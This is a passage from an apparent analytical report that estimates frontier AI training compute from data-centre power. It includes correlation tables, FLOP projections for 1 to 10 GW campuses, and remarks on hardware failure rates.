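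| Site power | Linked factors | Correlation | High ÷ low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 GW | None | 0 | 17 |
| 1 GW | Duration and chip efficiency | −0.7 | 13 |
| 1 GW | Duration and share of the campus | −0.5 | 11 |
| 1 GW | Duration and share of the campus | +0.5 | 25 |
| 1–5 GW | None | 0 | 26 |
| 1–5 GW | Duration and site power | −0.5 | 17 |
| 1–5 GW | Duration and site power | +0.5 | 37 |

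Epoch's own range for 1–5 GW, 1e28 to 3e29, is 30-fold, within the spread of the last three rows.

The correlation between a run's duration and its share of the campus has a large effect on the estimate because both ranges are wide, but it could be positive or negative. It would be negative if developers make up for giving a run only half of their chips by training for longer, and positive if they give their most important models both more chips and more time. Few developers disclose both numbers, so published runs don't settle the question.

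Combining number format and utilization into one range also accounted for the correlation between them. Treating them as separate log-normal factors with a correlation of about −0.75 would give the same 4.4-fold range. Treating them as independent would widen the overall range for 1 GW from 17-fold to 26-fold. Epoch's published list of correlations doesn't include this pair. The omission probably mattered less in 2024, when Epoch expected FP8 to double a chip's speed, than it does for chips that run 8-bit arithmetic more than four times as fast as 16-bit.

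EPRI warns that its three growth rates aren't independent either, although its simulation treats them that way. A breakthrough in chip efficiency, for example, might lead companies to train larger models instead of using less power. This dependence is a serious problem for a forecast of power demand. It matters less for a campus with a fixed power connection, where any efficiency gain goes into more computation as long as the operator can buy the new chips.

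### Results for 1, 2, 5 and 10 GW

Training compute rises in proportion to site power if nothing else changes. In the last column, the run uses the whole campus for 200 days, and all other assumptions are set to their central values.

| Site power | Half the campus, 100 days | 80% range | Whole campus, 200 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 GW | 9.1e27 FLOP | 2.2e27–3.7e28 | 3.7e28 FLOP |
| 2 GW | 1.8e28 FLOP | 4.4e27–7.3e28 | 7.3e28 FLOP |
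| 5 GW | 4.6e28 FLOP | 1.1e28–1.8e29 | 1.8e29 FLOP |
| 10 GW | 9.1e28 FLOP | 2.2e28–3.7e29 | 3.7e29 FLOP |

A run of 2e29 FLOP, the size Epoch projected in 2024 for 2030, would need a campus of about 5.5 GW if the developer used all of it for 200 days. That is close to Epoch's 6 GW and near the bottom of EPRI's 4–16 GW range. Finishing the same run in 100 days would need an 11 GW campus, or 22 GW if the run used only half of it. A run of 5e29 FLOP, 1,000 times Grok 4, would need about 14 GW even if it used the whole campus for 200 days.

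The rows for 5 and 10 GW are probably somewhat optimistic, because larger clusters lose more time to failures. If the chips of 2030 draw about as much power as Rubin GPUs and fail as often as the H100s in Meta's 32,000-GPU jobs, a run on the 3 million chips in a 10 GW campus would be interrupted every 100 seconds. Keeping goodput at 80% would require recovery software much better than anything developers have described, or splitting the site into groups of chips that can keep training while others restart.
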